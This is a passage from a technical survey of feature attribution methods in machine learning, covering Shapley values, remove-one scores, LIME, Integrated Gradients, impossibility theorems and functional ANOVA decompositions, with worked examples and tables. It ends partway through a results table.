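The objection is stronger in a larger example, a linear model with 100 features all correlated at 0.6. The total distance was 1.65 for the Shapley value and 1.49 for removing one feature at a time. Remove-one scores were also the hardest to estimate accurately, which is a reason to mix sizes instead of relying on one. WeightedSHAP tries a list of weightings, 13 in the experiments on real data, and keeps the one that does best on a measure the user chooses. In the 100-feature example, it reduced the distance to 0.77.

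Kwon and Zou also report faster recovery than the Shapley value on eight real datasets. Some of that advantage is built in, because equal weighting is one of the options on the list and the method chooses among them by the same measure. Better evidence is that the rankings also did well on a measure the method had not optimized, the accuracy of predictions from the top features. Kwon and Zou acknowledge that there is no agreed metric for attributions, so the best weights for one user may be wrong for another.

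### What users make of the scores

Shapley values have a reputation for being hard to read. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts to judge explanations against European data protection law, and one participant called the SHAP plot "too difficult for me". Covert and colleagues see a trade-off between simplicity and completeness, and suggest that a short list of features may serve people without technical training better than a full set of scores.

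Rago and colleagues tested part of this with the QCancer tool. They compared Shapley values with remove-one scores, using the same healthy patient as the baseline, so the two methods differed only in the summary. The participants, 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, said they understood and trusted the remove-one explanations more in both groups. But some remove-one explanations were charts and others were text, while all the Shapley explanations were charts. Among the public, average self-rated understanding out of 10 was 5.6 for Shapley charts, 5.5 for remove-one charts and 6.6 for remove-one text. The students rated their understanding of remove-one charts higher than that of Shapley charts, but the difference could be chance. They did trust the remove-one charts more.

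When participants had to pick the correct definition of a score from four options, they did no better with the simpler summary. Only the medical students reliably did better than guessing, and only for remove-one scores. Much of the simpler summary's apparent advantage therefore seems to come from the wording, and neither group understood either kind of score well.

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, kept the Shapley value fixed and varied the removal rule across eight versions. Thirty-seven people, including professional fraud analysts, produced 3,735 case reviews. No version reliably made their decisions more accurate than showing no explanation, but several made them more confident. With conditional removal, the odds of reporting higher confidence rose by 58%. Explanations that concentrated credit on fewer features were associated with lower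 confidence, which doesn't fit the idea that shorter explanations are always easier. Because the study included no other summary, it doesn't show whether these effects are specific to the Shapley value or would occur with any set of scores.

### How many model calls each rule needs

The rules also differ enormously in cost. The table counts the values of *u* that an exact answer needs for a general model.

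| Summary | Values of *u* | With 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one, or include one | d + 1 | 21 |
| Best set of exactly k features | $\binom{d}{k}$ | 15,504 for k = 5 |
| Shapley, Banzhaf, mean when included, additive model over all subsets | 2^d | 1,048,576 |
| Selection with a threshold or a price | up to 2^d | 1,048,576 |

Baseline removal and surrogates need one run of the model per value, but averaging over 100 rows of data needs 100. With that averaging, removing one feature at a time takes about 2,000 runs in total, and exact Shapley values take over 100 million.

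The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard, so computer scientists don't expect a fast exact method that works for every set function. A model's structure can make the computation faster. For example, TreeSHAP uses the branches of decision trees to finish in polynomial time. Selection methods usually give approximate answers too. Minimal Image Representation never restores a segment it has removed, and Meaningful Perturbations lets each pixel be partly removed so that it can use gradients.

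For other models, analysts estimate Shapley values from a sample of subsets. One method adds the features one by one in a random order and records each change, which yields one marginal contribution per feature from *d* + 1 values of *u*. KernelSHAP instead fits the weighted regression to a sample of subsets. Both methods become more accurate if each order is paired with its reverse, or each subset with the subset of all the features it leaves out. *Shapley Values* (2025) compares these paired versions on a problem with ten features. A pair of orders gives a more precise estimate than a pair of subsets, but it requires 20 values of *u* instead of 2, and KernelSHAP is the better choice when running the model takes most of the computing time.

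The required sample grows much more slowly than 2^d. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) shows that sample sizes growing like *d* log⁴ *d* are sufficient for KernelSHAP, and *d* log² *d* for LeverageSHAP, a version that samples subsets by their influence on the regression. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) proves that the sample size grows like *d* log *d* for the Banzhaf value. For an image with 196 patches, *d* log² *d* is about 5,500, while there are about 10^59 possible subsets. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the real numbers may be considerably larger.

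Recent estimators save more calls by learning the shape of *u*. The method in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) fits a model, such as an ensemble of trees, to the sampled values and then corrects the fitted model's errors with further sampling. *ShaplEIG* (2026) describes the tree version as state of the art, but objects that it and its predecessors fix their sampling scheme before any values are observed. *ShaplEIG* and *ShapleyOG* (2026) instead use the values already observed to choose the next subset, which is worthwhile when each run of the model being explained is slow.

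Much of the computation can also be done in advance, by training a second network to output the scores directly. Explaining a new input then takes one pass through that network. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues did this for all eight of their versions, because fraud systems have to respond within milliseconds. They checked the results against long runs of KernelSHAP. The top feature matched 90% of the time when removed features were set to zero, but only 63% of the time under conditional removal.

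## The approximation view: attribution as a simple stand-in for the model

LIME and KernelSHAP get their scores by fitting an additive model to the predictions for altered inputs. Covert and colleagues treat this fit as one of several ways to summarize the effects of removal. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, make it the basis of a rival account. They argue that eight popular methods all approximate the model around one input with a simple function, and that the scores are this function's coefficients. Four of the eight are gradient methods, which the removal view leaves out.

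### Fitting a simple function near an input

Han and colleagues define a local function approximation as

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\big[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\big]$$

Here x0 is the input to explain, ξ is a random disturbance drawn from the distribution 𝒵, and 𝒢 is a class of simple functions, in practice linear ones. The loss ℓ measures the mismatch between *f* and *g* at the disturbed input. It must be zero only when *f* and *g* agree on the whole neighborhood (all inputs the disturbance can produce).

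The eight methods use three kinds of disturbance. They add random noise to the input, multiply the whole input by a random factor, or set some features to zero. Their two losses are squared error, which compares outputs, and gradient matching, which compares slopes.

A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so its best match to a model with varying slopes is the average of those slopes. With added noise, this gives

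$$w = \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\nabla f(x_0 + \xi)\big]$$

This is SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input to get cleaner heatmaps. If the noise shrinks to nothing, only the plain gradient at x0 remains. If a random factor between 0 and 1 scales the input instead, matching the slopes brings in an extra factor of x0:

$$w = x_0 \odot \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\nabla f(\xi x_0)\big]$$

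The symbol ⊙ means multiplication feature by feature. The expression is Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros. It averages each feature's gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the feature's change.

The table shows the methods applied to the input (1,1) of the two-feature model, *f* = 8x1 + 4x1x2. Gradients need continuous inputs, so here the formula holds for all numbers, not just 0 and 1.

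| Method | Neighborhood | Loss | Scores of x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Vanishingly small noise | Gradient matching | (12, 4) |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | Gradient matching | (12, 4) |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise | Squared error | (12, 4) |
| Gradient × Input | Input scaled by a factor close to 1 | Gradient matching | (12, 4) |
| Integrated Gradients | Input scaled by a factor from 0 to 1 | Gradient matching | (10, 2) |
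| Occlusion | One feature set to zero | Squared error | (12, 4) |
| KernelSHAP | Random features set to zero, Shapley weights | Squared error | (10, 2) |
| LIME | Random features set to zero, more weight near the input | Squared error | Depends on the weights |

Gradients match occlusion here, and Integrated Gradients matches the Shapley value, because the formula is linear in each feature when the others are held fixed. Adding a term such as x1²x2 would make the methods in each pair give different results.

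Some of the methods fit the definition less closely than they appear to in the table. For occlusion, *g* has to approximate the drop in the prediction when a feature is removed, not the prediction itself. In LIME, *g* receives a list of which features are on or off, while *f* receives the actual values. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true function approximation if the model's inputs are continuous.

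They also exclude DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. These methods can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, so their scores can't approximate that function.

### No explanation is accurate everywhere

A linear function that matches a curved model in one place will miss it somewhere else. To make this precise, Han and colleagues define the distance from the model to the class of simple functions as the worst error of the best candidate:

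$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\; \max_{x}\; \ell(f, g, x)$$

Under their no-free-lunch theorem, any explanation *g*\*, however accurate on its own neighborhood, has a largest error of at least *d* on some other neighborhood of the same input.

In the proof, the new neighborhood is the line segment from x0 to the input where *g*\* has its largest error. That error is at least *d*, because even the best simple function has an error of at least *d* somewhere.

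Suppose the model is *f*(x) = x² for x between 0 and 2, and we want to explain its output at x = 1. The tangent 2x − 1 is almost exact near x = 1, but at x = 2 it gives 3 where the model gives 4. Every straight line differs from the curve by at least 0.5 somewhere in this range, so *d* is 0.5 if we measure absolute error.

The theorem makes no assumptions about the type of model or data, but its conclusion is weaker than its name suggests. The new neighborhood can stretch across the whole input space, and the result needs only one point there where the explanation fits the model badly. The theorem shows that no explanation can be called best until someone has chosen a neighborhood. It doesn't show that every method does equally well on average, or that a user has no reason to prefer one neighborhood. If the model is itself a member of 𝒢, *d* is zero and the theorem places no limit on how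 well an explanation can fit.

### A rule for choosing a method

Han and colleagues base their advice on that exception. They argue that if the model is already simple, the explanation should reproduce it. They call this model recovery and recommend methods that achieve it for the type of data at hand.

For the model *f*(x) = 3x at x = 2, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the coefficient 3. The other five methods return 6, the coefficient times the input, which Han and colleagues count as a failure. The failure is mild, since 6 is how much the feature adds compared with zero, and dividing it by the input gives back 3.

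The sine wave *f*(x) = sin(πx) is a harder case. At x = 1, switching the feature off changes the input from 1 to 0, and the output is zero at both. Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP therefore give the feature a score of zero, which rescaling cannot change, even though the output falls steeply as x passes through 1.

For continuous features, they recommend SmoothGrad, plain gradients, C-LIME, or Integrated Gradients without the final multiplication by the input. For yes/no features, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion. For features with several distinct values, none of the eight methods passes, and they suggest designing a new one. Many real tables mix these types, and the rule doesn't identify a method for such tables.

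They tested the account on two datasets. One has 2,938 records of life expectancy by country and year, with 20 features. The other has 9,871 applications for home equity credit, with 24 features. For each dataset, they trained a linear or logistic regression and three neural networks, and explained 100 randomly chosen test cases.

- They computed seven of the methods with standard software and again as local approximations. Each method's two versions were closer to each other than to other methods. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad formed one group, and the remaining five formed another.
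- With the linear regression, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad recovered the model's coefficients. The other five recovered the coefficients times the inputs.
- They ranked features by score and disturbed the lowest-ranked ones, which should barely change the prediction. When they set those features to zero, the five methods that use scaling or removal did best. When they added Gaussian noise, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

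The last result matters most for users because it means that the disturbance used in the test largely determines which method scores best. The evidence on curved models is weaker. On the life expectancy data, the linear regression had a test error of 9.80 × 10⁻⁵ and the network with three hidden layers had 8.23 × 10⁻⁵, so the network may not have had much curvature to explain.

### Fourteen methods as ways to divide Taylor terms

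Linear functions have no interaction terms, so each method must decide what to do with the model's interactions. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, describe the methods by this decision. They start from a Taylor expansion, which writes a smooth function as a sum of terms such as x1, x1x2 and x1²x2 around a baseline *b*. Then they group the terms by the features involved:

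$$f(x) = f(b) + \sum_i \psi(i) + \sum_{|S|>1} J(S)$$

The independent effect ψ(i) collects the terms that contain only feature *i*. The interaction effect J(S) collects the terms that contain exactly the features in *S*. Each attribution is then a weighted sum of these effects:

$$a_i = \sum_j w_{i,j}\,\psi(j) + \sum_{|S|>1} w_{i,S}\,J(S)$$

One of their examples is a model that recognizes a study from the objects in a picture, with the output 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book. If all three objects are present, the output is 5. The Shapley value gives the book 3 plus a third of the interaction, or 3.67, and the desk and the lamp 0.67 each. Occlusion gives the whole interaction to every object involved, so the scores are 5, 2 and 2, which add up to 9.

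Deng and colleagues also prove that J(S) equals the Harsanyi dividend, which in game theory measures what a group achieves beyond all its smaller groups. One can therefore compute J(S) by baseline removal, without derivatives. In the two-feature model, it is 12 − 8 − 0 + 0 = 4. Functional ANOVA has similar joint terms, but defines them by averaging over data.

Integrated Gradients also depends on the exponents in each term, which can't be determined by removing features. At (1,1), the models x1x2 and x1²x2 both output 1, and both output 0 if either feature is zero, so any method that only sets these features to zero gives the two models the same attributions. Integrated Gradients splits the output of x1x2 equally between the features but gives x1 two thirds of the output of x1²x2, because x1 supplies two of its three factors.

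| Method | Rule for an interaction | Scores for x1²x2 at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | Equal shares | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Integrated Gradients | Shares in proportion to the exponents | (2/3, 1/3) |
| Occlusion | The whole term to each feature | (1, 1) |

Gradient × Input does not fit this scheme neatly. Deng and colleagues describe it as keeping a single first-order term, but that term comes from an expansion around the input, not the baseline. For the two-feature model at (1,1), the method gives 12 and 4, while the first-order terms around zero are 8 and 0.

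Deng and colleagues propose that a faithful attribution should cover nearly all the terms, give no part of a term to features outside it, and distribute each term exactly once. Six of the fourteen methods meet all three requirements, including the Shapley value, Integrated Gradients and both forms of DeepLIFT. Occlusion fails because it counts interactions repeatedly. Treating this as a failure assumes the efficiency axiom, which not every use of the scores requires. The requirements don't determine whether it is better to split a term equally or proportionally. Deng and colleagues suggest that equal shares may suit images, since proportional shares tend to favor bright pixels.

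In tests on handwritten digits, the formulas for seven methods matched the actual scores almost perfectly for quadratic models and to within 2.7% for a small neural network. This was an easy test because the baseline was close to the input, where first- and second-order terms describe a smooth model well. The theory also requires smooth networks. The common ReLU networks have kinks in their outputs, so the theory covers them only through smooth substitutes.

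### Joining removal and gradients in one score

Instead of only classifying the two families, Fanale (2026), in *GRALIS*, combines them in a single score:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{c_i}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} w(S)\,\pi(S)\,(x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i f\big(x^{(S,\alpha)}\big)\,d\alpha$$

The weight w(S) comes from the Shapley value, π(S) is a LIME-style kernel, and c_i rescales the weights to sum to 1. The integral comes from Integrated Gradients. Feature *i* and the features in *S* move together from the baseline to their actual values, while the others stay at the baseline.

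For the two-feature model with a constant kernel, x1 gets 8 when it moves alone and 10 when it moves with x2, so its score is 9. The values for x2 are 0 and 2, so its score is 1. The scores sum to 10 instead of 12 because the method counts only half of the interaction of 4. More generally, Fanale proves that in models without powers, an interaction among *d* features enters the total at 1/*d* of its size.

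A non-constant kernel can also break symmetry. For the model x1x2 at (1,2) with a baseline of zeros, each feature has a Shapley value of 1. With a kernel of width 1, Fanale's formula gives x1 a score of 0.12 and x2 a score of 0.38.

Fanale also proves that any score for a feature that is linear and continuous in the feature's marginal contributions can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum or integral of them. This result covers SHAP, Integrated Gradients, and LIME with a fixed sample. But the contributions and weights can differ between methods, and even between features, so this common form doesn't put the scores on a common scale. Changing the kernel's width also doesn't turn GRALIS into KernelSHAP or LIME. GRALIS is best understood as a new method with known errors, and whether to use it still depends on whether the mixture explains models better than its components do.

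### What the approximation view gains and loses

Under the approximation view, attributions can disagree because two linear functions can each be accurate in their own neighborhood and still have different coefficients. This view also makes an explanation testable, because *g* predicts the model's output at nearby inputs and an analyst can measure the error. The removal view has no comparable notion of error, since a correctly computed score is just the result of the three choices.

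However, the approximation view covers far fewer methods. The permutation test and SAGE explain performance over a dataset, so they have no single input around which to fit a function. Selection methods such as L2X return a set of features rather than a function. Han and colleagues can add a penalty that leaves only a few nonzero coefficients, but that serves a different goal from finding features that are enough to preserve the output.

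The approximation view also leaves almost no choice of how to remove features. It treats LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion as all setting missing features to zero. With conditional removal, the prediction for x2 = 1 was 10.8 because x1 usually matches x2 in the data. That number isn't the model's output at any perturbed input, so it doesn't fit naturally into an approximation of *f* alone.

### Opposite models with the same scores

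*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of methods, we can't safely infer from a positive score that raising the feature would raise the output, or from a score of zero that the feature doesn't matter. People often make both inferences. For example, the paper cites a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the outcome.

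The theorem covers attributions that are both complete and linear. An attribution is complete if it satisfies the efficiency axiom, so that its scores sum to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline distribution. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with marginal removal meet both conditions. SHAP with conditional removal is generally not linear when features are correlated. For example, it gave x2 a score of 1.6 in a model that ignores x2.

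Bilodeau and colleagues make two further assumptions:

- The feature varies continuously around the input, and the baseline distribution puts some probability outside the small interval the user asks about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behavior inside the interval with straight-line pieces outside it. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this condition for piecewise linear behavior.

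The user wants to tell two behaviors apart from the scores, for example whether the output rises or falls with income. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models with one behavior, that the user's test detects it. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models with the other behavior, that the test correctly rejects it. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

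A coin flip already achieves equality, so no test based on the scores has a better guarantee than guessing.

The proof constructs models that behave as differently as we like near the input but receive the same score. Suppose one feature has input 1 and baseline 0. One model is *f*(x) = x. Another equals 2 − x between 0.9 and 1.1, then bends to reach 0 at x = 0. Both output 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so both get a score of 1, although one is rising at the input and the other is falling. If we bend both models to output 1 at the baseline instead, both scores become 0.

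The construction needs only one active feature, and in that case the remove-one, include-one and Banzhaf scores all equal the Shapley value under baseline or marginal removal. The same pair of models is therefore also a counterexample for those summaries, even though they are not complete in general.

The guarantee concerns the worst models in the class, and trained models could be better behaved. However, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that errors are common even for random curves of the form *ax*ⁿ − x, where *a* follows a standard normal distribution. Under their conditions on the baseline, the score has the wrong sign in at least a quarter of cases. For example, with n = 2, an input of 1, and a baseline that is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability, the slope is 2*a* − 1 and the score is 0.36*a* − 1. These have opposite signs when *a* is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31% of the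 time.

They also ran experiments on eight datasets of tables and images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and explained 20 test examples. To find the correct answers, they moved one feature in 20 steps across 10% of its range in each direction, and recorded whether the output tended to rise and whether it varied unusually much. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both questions. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

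Another reply is that Shapley values were never meant to answer these questions. They divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features, and the theorem doesn't show that this division is wrong. But this reply doesn't justify the common ways of using Shapley values. For a question about one feature, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing that feature and running the model repeatedly, which takes little compute and answers the question directly. This advice is less helpful to someone who doesn't yet know which of a thousand features to ask about.

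The theorem does not apply to plain gradients when changes to the input are small enough, because the gradient is the local slope. How small the changes must be depends on the model. A constant function and *c*(x − x0)² both have zero gradient at x0, but with a large enough *c* the second can rise by any amount within any fixed interval around x0. Bilodeau and colleagues state their positive result for a whole class of differentiable models with a single interval size, but no single size can work for the whole class unless the curvature is limited.

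### When an explanation narrows down the model

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask whether an explanation reveals anything substantial about the model, which is a broader question than the one about rising or falling. They assume that the user knows the prediction at x0 and a class of functions that contains the model. Many functions in the class give that prediction, and the explanation rules out those that would have received a different explanation.

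They call the explanation informative if the remaining functions form a strictly less complex class. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random labels of +1 and −1 on *n* points drawn from the data. An explanation that rules out only a few odd functions is therefore uninformative if the rest can still match any labels.

In the two-feature model, an explanation can greatly narrow the range of possible predictions. Suppose a user knows how common each of the four inputs is, that the prediction at (1,1) is 12, and that the marginal Shapley values are 5.1 and 1.1, but doesn't know the other three predictions. The scores imply that the prediction at (1,0) is 8 higher than the one at (0,1), and that the average prediction is 5.8. These two equations leave only one of the three unknown predictions free to vary.

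With continuous inputs and flexible models, this advantage disappears. Marginal Shapley values depend only on the average prediction and on the model's outputs at points that share at least one feature value with x0. A decision tree of unlimited depth can put each of the *n* random points in its own tiny box, where no point shares a feature value with x0, and give that box any label. It can then use the rest of the space to produce the required scores, so the scores don't limit which labels the tree can match.

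| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions with bounded outputs | Functions whose gradients are bounded and change at a bounded rate |
| SHAP with marginal removal | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth, if *n* is large enough |
| Some input with a different predicted class | Trees of any depth and all continuous functions with bounded outputs | Trees of limited depth, if *n* is large enough |
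| The closest input with a different predicted class | | Even trees of any depth and all continuous functions with bounded outputs |

These results assume that the data distribution has a density, so each individual input has probability zero, and that the explanations have no estimation error. The closest input with a different class succeeds, unlike an arbitrary one, because it guarantees that the prediction stays the same throughout a region around x0. Practical software usually searches for a nearby input that may not be the closest, so it doesn't offer this guarantee.

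A developer can also make an explanation informative by promising that it is stable, which means stating a radius around x0 and a limit on how fast the explanation changes within it. Günther and colleagues prove that this works for gradients if the model's gradients are bounded. They find it hard to see how current local explanations, without such a promise or evidence that the model is simple, could be suitable for audits or for the right to an explanation in the European Union's AI Act.

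They anticipate the objection that a local explanation should only give reasons for one decision, not help anyone reconstruct the model. They answer that these methods all compute their results from the model's behavior at other inputs, so an explanation always narrows down how the model could behave elsewhere, and one can ask by how much. They add that better presentation can't supply information the explanation doesn't contain.

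That answer justifies the question, but "not informative" still means less than it sounds. Even for trees of unlimited depth, the prediction and the Shapley values together reveal the model's exact average output. The definition doesn't count this as informative because the tree can still match any finite set of labels. It also gives only a yes or no, without measuring how much an explanation reveals. Gradients determine a linear model completely and become less useful as the permitted curvature grows. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know how much curvature is too much in practice.

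*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which concerns retraining. If two features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models can depend on different ones. A ranking that is faithful to each model then has to change between them, so no ranking can be faithful, stay stable under retraining, and still put every pair of features in order. The core proof takes four lines, and the paper includes a version checked in the proof language Lean.

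## The decomposition view: disagreement traced to dependence and interaction

The approximation view merges a model's interactions into scores for single features, while Fumagalli and colleagues start from the interactions themselves. They still remove features, but they arrange the main options for removal and summary on two scales, whereas Covert and colleagues list many options for each choice. One scale ranks removal rules by how much of the dependence between features they include in the scores, and the other ranks summaries by how much of each interaction they assign to the features involved.

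### Splitting a model into main effects and interactions

Functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) is an old statistical tool that writes a model as a constant plus one term for every feature, every pair of features and every larger group:

$$f(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq D} f_S(x_S)$$

The term for the empty set is the constant, the terms for single features are main effects, and the terms for larger groups are interaction effects. We compute them from the smallest group up. The constant is the prediction when we know no features. A main effect is the prediction when we know one feature, minus the constant. The interaction effect of a pair is the prediction when we know both features, minus the constant and the two main effects. In general,

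$$f_S(x_S) = F(x_S) - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} f_T(x_T)$$

so each term contains only what the smaller groups cannot account for. *F* can follow any removal rule, and each rule gives its own decomposition. For the two-feature model *f* = 8x1 + 4x1x2 at the input (1,1), the terms in each row add up to the prediction of 12:

| Removal | Constant | Main effect of x1 | Main effect of x2 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
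| Zeros | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Marginal | 5.8 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Conditional | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.0 | −4.6 |

When removed features are set to zero, the decomposition returns the terms of the formula. Fumagalli and colleagues prove more generally that if a Taylor series represents the model, the effects under baseline removal are the same grouped Taylor terms that Deng and colleagues use. With conditional removal, the interaction is negative. Each feature alone already predicts a high output, largely because it carries information about the other, so the main effects count the shared information twice and the interaction subtracts the duplicate.

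The Möbius transform applies the same subtraction to a set function:

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, u(T)$$

For three features, the formula starts with *u* for all three and subtracts *u* for each pair. That removes each single feature's contribution once too often, so the formula adds *u* for each single feature, then subtracts *u* for the empty set. The result, *m*, is also called the Harsanyi dividend. Summing *m* over all subsets of a group, including the empty set, gives *u* for that group.

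Functional ANOVA splits a function, while the Möbius transform splits a table of 2^d numbers. If *u* is the prediction for one input, *m*(S) equals the ANOVA effect of *S* at that input.

### How much dependence each removal rule lets in

Baseline removal accounts for none of the dependence between features, marginal removal for only the dependence among the removed features, and conditional removal for all of it. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the three rules give the same decomposition if the features are independent, the baseline sets each feature to its average, and the model is a sum of products in which no feature is raised to a power above one.

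When features are correlated, conditional removal can give a large interaction effect to a model with no joint term in its formula. An example is the model x1 + x2, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. At the input (1,1), baseline removal with zeros and marginal removal both give main effects of 1 and 1 and no interaction. With conditional removal, knowing that x1 is 1 raises the expected value of x2 to 0.9, and vice versa, so each main effect is 1.9 and the interaction is −1.8.

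This result depends partly on the choice of decomposition. *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) describes an alternative for dependent features, which Giles Hooker proposed in 2007. It requires each interaction term to be uncorrelated with every function of only some of its features. Under that rule, x1 + x2 splits into x1 and x2 with no interaction term, however correlated the two features are. But the calculation has to start with the largest group of features and work down, and researchers rarely carry it out in full for more than a few features.

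### How much interaction each summary counts

To isolate the second scale, Fumagalli and colleagues use a model with three independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1:

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$$

All three removal rules now give the same decomposition, with zeros as the baseline, and each term of the formula is one effect. The summaries differ only in the weights they give these effects in the score of x1:

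| Score of x1 | x1 | x2 | x1x2 | x1x2x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure (include one) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial (Shapley value) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Full (remove one) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For any set function, the score of feature *i* is

$$a_i = m(\{i\}) + \sum_{S \ni i,\ |S| \ge 2} w_S\, m(S)$$

where the weight w_S is 0 for the pure effect, 1/|S| for the partial effect and 1 for the full effect. Enouen and Liu consider this the more intuitive definition of the Shapley value, since it says only that each interaction is split equally among its members. The Banzhaf value also lies between the extremes but gives x1 a quarter of the three-way term instead of a third.

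Giving a feature a larger share of its interactions can raise or lower its score. At the input (1,1,1), x1 scores 1, 1.83 and 3 for the pure, partial and full effects. At (1,1,−2), the three-way term is −2, so the scores are 1, 0.83 and 0.

### One prediction, the variance or the error

Fumagalli and colleagues apply both scales to three set functions, which they call explanation games. The local game tracks one prediction. The risk game tracks the negative average loss over a dataset. The sensitivity game tracks the variance of *F* across the dataset, and so measures how much of the variation in the predictions a group of features accounts for:

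$$u(S) = \mathrm{Var}\big[F(X_S)\big]$$

Variance isn't one of the six behaviors on the 2021 list, but it is close to one of them, the dataset loss against the model's output. With conditional removal and squared error, the two differ only by a constant.

If the features are independent, the Möbius transform of the sensitivity game gives the variance of each ANOVA effect, which can't be negative. Dependence adds covariances between effects, which can be negative. In the two-feature model with conditional removal, the prediction variance is 34.36. x1 alone accounts for 33.64 and x2 alone for 25, so the interaction is 34.36 − 33.64 − 25 = −24.28. The score of x1 is 33.64 for the pure effect, 21.50 for the partial effect and 9.36 for the full effect.

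The risk game can give odd results when marginal removal breaks the dependence between features. For a neural network that predicts Californian house prices, latitude and longitude each had a negative pure importance but a strong positive interaction. Marginal removal paired a house's true latitude with longitudes from other houses, which gave the wrong locations and made the predictions worse than the overall average. Fumagalli and colleagues advise caution with pure effects in the risk game unless the removal is conditional.

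### Scores for groups and interactions

The framework adds the choice of whether to score single features, groups or interactions, which the 2021 account does not cover. A group score treats several features as one unit. An interaction score subtracts what the members and smaller groups contribute. In the three-feature model, the pure score of x1 and x2 as a group is x1 + x2 + x1x2, while their pure interaction is only x1x2. The full version of each score also includes x1x2x3.

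The partial version is less settled because game theorists have proposed several extensions of the Shapley value to interactions, which divide the larger terms differently. When the explanation stops at pairs, a pair gets half of a three-way term under the Shapley interaction index and the later Faith-SHAP, but a third under the Shapley–Taylor index. The pair's share of a ten-feature term is 1/9 under the Shapley interaction index, 3/55 under Faith-SHAP and 1/45 under Shapley–Taylor. An analyst who moves from features to pairs therefore has to choose among indices that all reduce to the ordinary Shapley value for single features.

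Fumagalli and colleagues give an example from a version of DistilBERT (a small language model from 2019) trained to rate film reviews from −1 to 1. The model gave "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" a score of 0.81, and 0.54 when every word was masked. The word "but" had a negative pure effect and a positive Shapley value. The pair scores show that the sign changed because "but" had strong positive interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable". A reader with only the single-word scores could see that the two summaries disagreed about "but", though not which words were responsible.

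### Four questions for users

To choose a method, Fumagalli and colleagues suggest that users answer four questions:

1. Should the explanation cover one prediction or the model's general behavior?
2. Should it score single features, groups or interactions?
3. Should it reflect the dependence between features not at all, partly or fully?
4. Should it count larger interactions not at all, partly or fully?

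The last two answers give a position in a grid, which places many familiar methods:

| Removal | Pure | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | ArchAttribute | SHAP with a baseline | Occlusion |
| Marginal | Partial dependence plot | SHAP as usually computed | Permutation test |
| Conditional | M plot | SHAP and SAGE as defined | PredDiff |

ArchAttribute scores a feature or group by adding it to the baseline. A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction as one feature varies and the others take values from the data. An M plot does the same, but the other features take values that are likely given the value of the varied feature.

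The questions are easier to answer than "SHAP or occlusion?" because they concern what the user wants to know. The user still needs some knowledge of the consequences. Full effects with conditional removal can be close to zero for every feature, even though "fully" sounds like the safe answer to both of the last two questions.

The grid covers LIME only partly, because LIME weights its samples by their distance from the input. It does not include counterfactual examples or methods that select features without scoring them. Interaction scores also take more computation, because a pure or full interaction among *s* features needs 2^s values of *u*, though the same values can be reused for several explanations.

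### An experiment with correlated features

Fumagalli and colleagues tested the grid on four normally distributed features with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between every pair was 0, 0.5 or 0.9. The target was

$$2x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$$

plus a little noise, so x4 had no effect on it. They fitted a regression with the correct terms to 10,000 samples, which recovered the formula almost perfectly, and explained the input (1,1,1,1), averaging over 30 repetitions. With a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives these exact scores for x1, x2, x3 and x4:

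| Removal | Pure | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (zeros) | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 2.83, 2.83, 2.33, 0 | 4, 4, 3, 0 |
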